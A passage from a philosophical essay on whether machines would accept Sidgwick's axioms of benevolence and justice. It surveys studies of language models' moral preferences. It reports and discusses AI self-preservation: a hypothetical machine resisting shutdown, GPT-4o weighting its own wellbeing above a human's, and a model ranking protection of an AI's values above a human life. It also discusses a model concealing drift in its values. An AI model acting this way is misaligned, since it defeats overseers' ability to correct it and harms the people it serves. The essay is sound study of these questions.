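The machine's preferences violate none of Harsanyi's conditions. It consistently ranks outcomes by the number of tablets in stock and gambles by the expected number, so it prefers an even chance of three tablets or none to one tablet for certain. It has not been selfish either. Anna could say that the headache was hers, but the machine has no headache and may have no good of its own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's evolutionary argument does not help Ben here, because they aimed it at people's special concern for themselves and their families.

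The machine can even pass a test that requires giving everyone's good equal weight, because it gives each person's good a weight of zero. It still breaks the axiom of benevolence, since Sidgwick's second premise is that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, and that premise doesn't follow from consistency. Anyone who thinks the machine is irrational has to agree with Sidgwick that some ends are more reasonable than others.

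It can satisfy the axiom of justice just as easily. Its principle, "Whoever can add to the stock of tablets should do so", mentions no individual. If a second machine could save more tablets by taking the first one apart, the first would not object. A machine that wanted tablets only in its own store would object, but it could still say that every machine may fill its own store, much as an egoist can say that everyone may look after himself. And a machine that makes no claims about what is right cannot break a rule about making such claims consistently, which is also how Hare's amoralist escaped his argument.

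Some philosophers think that acting at all commits an agent to more than this. Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all other agents. Armstrong mentions Gewirth and the researcher A. Kornai, who has taken this claim as a starting point for work on machine morality. Gewirth reasoned that an agent needs freedom and well-being to act, so it must claim a right to them, and it must then grant the same right to every other agent. But the tablet machine can refuse to claim the right. It must keep running to guard its stock, so it will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, but it need not think that they are doing wrong.

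Machines may still have practical reasons to treat one another fairly. Suppose two machines, each with its own store, find 100 tablets. If they fight, they will destroy 40, and each has an even chance of getting the other 60, for an average of 30. If they split the tablets equally, each gets 50, so both should prefer that. But if one machine is strong enough to win 95 times in 100, it will fight, because fighting gets it 57 tablets on average. Ben cannot fight at all, so neither machine has this reason to give him anything.

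Bostrom describes how such a bargain might become more lasting. A machine that others do not trust will miss out on good deals, so it may change its own goals to keep its promises for their own sake, and let others inspect it to confirm the change. It would then keep its word even to a partner who had since become weak. This goes beyond calculating its own advantage, but the commitment would cover only those with whom it had once been worth bargaining.

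### Machines that meet debunking arguments

The tablet machine tries to get tablets but does not believe that they matter. A machine that held beliefs about what matters might be easier to argue with, because someone could ask where those beliefs came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems act on the right values. They do not assume that the arguments are sound, and even a bad argument can change a machine's values.

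Part of the problem is deciding which values are right. Many researchers propose human preferences. But if selection produced some of those preferences without regard to truth, a machine that adopted them would adopt our errors too. Dale and Saad give the example of a bias against digital minds, which people might have because of the kinds of cooperation available to their ancestors. If so, we would have to reconsider a decision to ignore what such minds prefer. The most ambitious debunking argument would discredit all our values, and then nobody could make even a reasonable guess about what to aim for.

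The other part is technical, and here Dale and Saad find something wrong with each obvious policy:

- Designers might try to keep debunking arguments away from the machine. The premises are scattered through biology and philosophy, and a powerful machine will probably have access to the internet. If it notices that someone has hidden the arguments, it may conclude that they would have justified a change in its values.
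- They might leave the arguments out of training and let the machine meet them later. Its values could then change after people had begun to rely on it, and it would have a motive to conceal the change.
- They might train it to revise its values in response to every such argument. It would soon stop being aligned with anything its designers intended.
- They might train it to accept only the good ones. It could then learn the wrong lesson from them. Having given up a bias against other species because the bias came from tribal feeling, it might give up the belief that friends and family matter, for the same reason.

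Whether that last result would be an error depends on the dispute about partiality. Dale and Saad suggest that beliefs about the importance of friends and family may be warranted. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would see the machine as partly right. Kahane's dilemma suggests a more worrying possibility, that a machine that applied the argument evenly might also give up the belief that pain is bad. It would then give Ben's good as much weight as anyone's but see no reason to hand him a tablet.

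Dale and Saad's worries do not apply to every machine, because an argument can make a machine give up its aims only if those aims depend on its beliefs about value. Häggström's paperclip machine could learn that its goal came from a careless programmer, agree that this is no evidence that paperclips are valuable, and carry on making them. Only a machine whose aims do depend on such beliefs could also come to accept benevolence because someone gave it a good reason.

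### What agreement with a machine would prove

Perry thought that if a machine came to accept Sidgwick's axioms, this could be evidence for them. By de Lazari-Radek and Singer's tests, the evidence would be strongest if the machine had reached the axioms independently and nobody could debunk its belief in them.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore does not apply to them. He adds that values help a mind pick out what is relevant, and that a planner with only a goal would have to consider far more possibilities than any computer could handle.

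This is a reason to expect language models to be less alien than the paperclip machine. It does not refute Armstrong's version of the thesis, which is only that very intelligent agents with strange goals can exist. Agents can also judge what is relevant without being benevolent, as competent burglars do. And if a model has absorbed its values from people, its agreement with Sidgwick may only reflect the influence of Sidgwick and his readers. Perry himself remarked that a system trained on human data would find only where "semi-rational beings, like ourselves, generally tend to converge".

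Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that a machine with an ethics of its own would have to work out moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found them inconsistent. Such a machine would be more like the Go program AlphaGo than the chess program Deep Blue. Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of positions and scoring them by rules that people had written. AlphaGo and its successors learned to play Go, the later ones by playing against themselves, and professional players began to study moves that the programs had discovered.

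Lu denies that current language models can reason morally, because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next word. This seems too quick, since Lu also holds that what counts is what a machine can do, not how it does it. By that standard, we would have to test whether a model can derive and revise principles, rather than rule this out because it predicts words.

The comparison with Go suggests a better experiment than asking a language model for its opinion. One could try to build a machine that had read no human ethics and see whether it came to give everyone's good equal weight. A program can teach itself Go because the rules determine who has won, but nobody has a comparable score for moral truth, so the designers would have to reward the machine for something else. If they rewarded cooperation, the machine might learn to care about its partners for the same reason that Singer's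 monkeys groom one another, and its concern would be no evidence for the axiom of benevolence. It would be more interesting if the machine also came to believe that it ought to help someone like Ben, who could do nothing for it and whose relief earned it no reward.

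## 2025–2026: What language models endorse and what they choose

Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about ethics, so they cannot show what a machine would conclude without it. But researchers can question them today. In some tests, they ask a model how far it agrees with a moral statement. In others, they have it choose repeatedly between outcomes and infer from its choices how much weight it gives to each.

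### Agreeing with benevolence

On the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Guy Kahane and colleagues published in 2018, people rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements measure impartial beneficence, the view that we should promote everyone's good even at a cost to ourselves. The other four measure instrumental harm, a willingness to hurt some people if others will benefit more. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reprints six of the statements. One is that people should care equally about the well-being of everyone on the planet and not favour those close to them, which is very close to the axiom of benevolence. Another permits torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

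Someone who accepts benevolence on the strong reading should agree with both kinds of statement. On Paytas's reading, a person could agree with the first kind and reject the second, because other duties limit what we may do to promote good.

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, put the nine statements to 15 models. They worded the instructions in six ways, some with the scale reversed, and asked each question ten times. These are some of the average scores:

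| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Ten of the 15 models scored significantly higher than ordinary people on impartial beneficence. Most of those that gave consistent answers scored lower on instrumental harm. Marraffini and colleagues call this combination an "artificial morality" that matches no particular moral theory, though it looks much like Paytas's version of Sidgwick.

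The high scores for impartial beneficence came mostly from small models. The larger ones scored close to ordinary people or below them, and GPT-4's average was slightly below the neutral point of 4, which indicates slight disagreement. If better reasoning led models to benevolence, we would expect larger models to score higher. But all these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 are far more capable.

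*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich 2026) shows how easily the effects of training can be mistaken for a moral view. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which does not, and asked whether better reasoning would make models more utilitarian in general. Himmelreich repeated their work with four newer OpenAI models and varied the wording. In the trolley problem, one can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o had seldom recommended diverting it because the words "Should I" triggered a safety refusal. When Himmelreich asked whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible, all four models, reasoning or not, gave utilitarian answers. In the footbridge version, where one has to push somebody in front of the trolley, the reasoning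 models tended to be more utilitarian, but they often refused to answer or said no.

### Models that deliberate in groups

Singer thought that people who reason with one another tend to move towards equal concern for everyone. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, judge moral dilemmas alone. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds, and each copy gave a final private rating.

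When the dilemma involved harming someone directly to benefit more people, every model rated the harm as more acceptable after group discussion. Across all six models, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great in groups as alone. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch.

This shift is not towards benevolence as Sidgwick stated it. When Keshmirian and colleagues used the Oxford scale, acceptance of instrumental harm rose significantly in five of the six individual models. Impartial beneficence fell significantly in three and rose significantly in none. Yet the paper's text reports a significant rise in impartial beneficence when all the models are pooled, and does not explain the conflict. This may be a sign error, since the paper elsewhere describes some negative coefficients as increases. The evidence that groups became more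 willing to accept harm is much stronger, because the results from the separate dilemmas support it.

These discussions may also have contained little reasoning. In one published transcript, two copies of a model discuss a parent whom an enemy doctor orders to hand over one of two children for fatal experiments. If the parent refuses, the doctor will take both. The first copy rates handing over a child 2 out of 7. Each copy then praises the other's analysis and raises its own rating, until both reach 6. They add very little to the argument after the first few turns, so their ratings seem to rise more because they agree with each other than because they discover something new.

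### Choices between lives and between dates

Anna might endorse equal concern on a questionnaire and still keep the tablet. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, therefore inferred models' values from choices, though the choices were still hypothetical. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers reversed the order of each pair to allow for any bias towards one position. They then fitted an average utility μ and a spread σ to each outcome, so that the chance of a model's choosing x over y was

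P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)).

The function Φ converts the gap between the averages into the probability that the model chooses x. With no gap, that probability is one half. If x's average is higher by 1 and both spreads are 1, it is about 76 per cent.

Such numbers predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a circle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. These models come close to meeting one of Harsanyi's conditions, but a consistent ranking can still give Ben no weight, as the example of the tablet machine showed.

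To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. They then found the numbers at which two countries' curves were level. GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It also put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Taken at face value, these weights break the axiom of benevolence, although the same model may deny having any such preference if someone asks it directly.

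For dates, they offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely. On such a curve, a sum t months away has the weight

w(t) = 1 / (1 + kt).

If k is 0.1, $1,500 in ten months counts as only $750, so the model takes $1,000 now. If we delay both payments by 60 months, the $1,000 counts as about $143 and the $1,500 as about $188, so the model chooses the $1,500. Ahmed thought other people could exploit this kind of reversal. The curve predicts it, but the experiment did not test for it, because one of the sums was always available immediately.

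Money is also a poor test of the axiom of prudence. A prudent person may prefer $1,000 now because she can invest it, but the axiom concerns the timing of good things in a life, not of payments. A choice between an hour of pain this year and an hour in five years would be a closer test, provided the question was about a person's life rather than the model's.

### Whether the choices measure anything stable

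A model forced to choose between two lives cannot answer that they matter equally. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

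This is strong evidence that a model can look biased because it is forced to choose. Someone who must take one of two identical tins may always take the left one without valuing it more. But breaking ties does not obviously explain an exchange rate of ten lives to one. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, so their experiment leaves that figure partly unexplained.

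Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, recalculated exchange rates for five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They cut the list to 50 outcomes and gave the models the same choices in five settings: with no stated task, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, where 1 means an identical order. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money that a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled from one setting to another.

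Human lives were among the outcomes whose ranking changed most between settings. While writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one person's death for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for two regions with the video script and for none in the other three settings. It is hard to say how much weight this model gives to a stranger's life, because the weight depends on the task it is doing at the time.

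*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the original method on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back. But the paper reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour. If that gap is real, a model could rank Ben's relief above its own convenience on every trial and still do nothing to help him.

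### Whether stronger models agree with one another

If reason leads to the axioms, better reasoners should agree more. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities. They suggested that the models had learned from overlapping text, which would produce agreement whether or not the shared view was true.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, seems to have found the opposite. He asked 21 models to rate the wrongness of 116 short scenes, such as a student copying answers in an exam or an employee joking with competitors about his firm's bad year. The scenes are based on a theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Models from the same company tended to cluster, and those from different companies weighted the concerns differently. He reports in the abstract that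 models differ from one another and from a sample of Americans, and that these differences are larger among more capable models.

His detailed results show more clearly that models are diverging from people than that they are diverging from each other. As most companies' models became more capable, they moved away from the human average in the same direction, giving less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. This is compatible with the convergence that Mazeika and colleagues found.

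A falling concern for loyalty is not necessarily progress towards equal concern for strangers, because someone can think that the disloyal employee did little wrong and still put their own family first. Kirgis also suspects that loyalty may conflict with honesty, which companies train their models to value.

### Swapping the parties

We can test whether a model applies the axiom of justice by swapping names. We tell it that Anna has the last tablet and Ben has a migraine, and ask what Anna should do. Then we exchange the names and ask again. The model's verdict on what the person with the tablet should do should be the same both times.

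The comparisons of countries come close to this. GPT-4o passed when it could choose "no preference" and failed when it could not. But swapping names can also change which person the question mentions first, and order alone affects models' answers. When Trhlik and colleagues asked which of two countries was more democratic or had better "vibes", models gave the same answer in both orders only about 80 per cent of the time. A proper test would have to vary the names and the order separately.

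*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) examines a related kind of consistency by keeping the situation fixed and changing the argument that follows it. In one example, the manager of a public library system must divide funds between rural and city branches. The prompt includes an argument that rural readers would gain more, followed by a question about whether favouring them is morally correct. If a model agrees with whichever argument it has just read, swapping names cannot test its verdict, because it has no settled one.

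Even perfect results would show little about benevolence, because both an egoist and a model that always tells the person with the tablet to keep it would pass the test. Making the model one of the parties would reveal more, since the axiom also rules out giving oneself special treatment merely for being oneself.

### How much an answer proves

Language models absorb views from human writing, and companies also train them to give answers that people approve of, so we would expect many of them to endorse equal concern even if reason did not require it. If reason did require it, a model might still fail to endorse it because of a safety refusal, an awkward prompt or poor reasoning.

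Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of endorsing the axiom of benevolence if reason compels us to accept it, and a 55 per cent chance if reason does not. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that reason compels us to accept the axiom should move to about 52 per cent if the model endorses it and about 47 per cent if the model does not. These figures are invented, but whenever the two chances are this close, the model's answer should not change anyone's mind much.

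The answers of a thousand models trained on similar text are not independent opinions. Under Sidgwick's fourth test, a model's dissent counts for little if its answer changes when it starts writing a school essay, because we then have more reason to suspect an error in the model than in ourselves.

What language models endorse might be evidence about what a good reasoner would believe, but Häggström also requires acting on that belief, which hypothetical choices cannot establish.

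### A more telling test

A better experiment would start models from different moral views and see how reasoning affected those views. Researchers could train copies of one model, equally good at reasoning, to favour the people of one town, the people of another, or the copy itself. Another copy would start with equal concern for everyone. All the copies would then examine their values at length, without any reward for reaching a particular answer.

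The experiment would need a comparison with a preference that reasoning ought to remove, such as the one in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026). Its researchers tell models that two currencies, the Tenit and the Tanas, have equal value, and that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. They then offer choices in which imitating this preference can cost up to half the expected winnings. If a copy could not use reasoning to give up a pointless preference between currencies, we could learn nothing about benevolence from its loyalty to a town.

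The researchers should also measure what the copies do when helping a stranger requires them to give up something they were trained to pursue. The researchers would need to allow ties, swap names and order, and vary the task. Khan and colleagues recommend registering designs in advance, which would make it harder to report only the prompts that gave the expected result.

It would be striking if the partial copies all moved to equal concern while the impartial copy stayed where it was, though they might only be returning to the views in the text they first learned from. To rule this out, researchers would have to train the original model on text that defended partiality as often and as well as impartiality, which would mean rewriting a good deal of law, religion and philosophy. The copy trained to favour itself would be the most informative. If it dropped the currency preference but kept its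 egoism after considering every argument against egoism, it would be in much the same position as the egoist whom Sidgwick could not refute.
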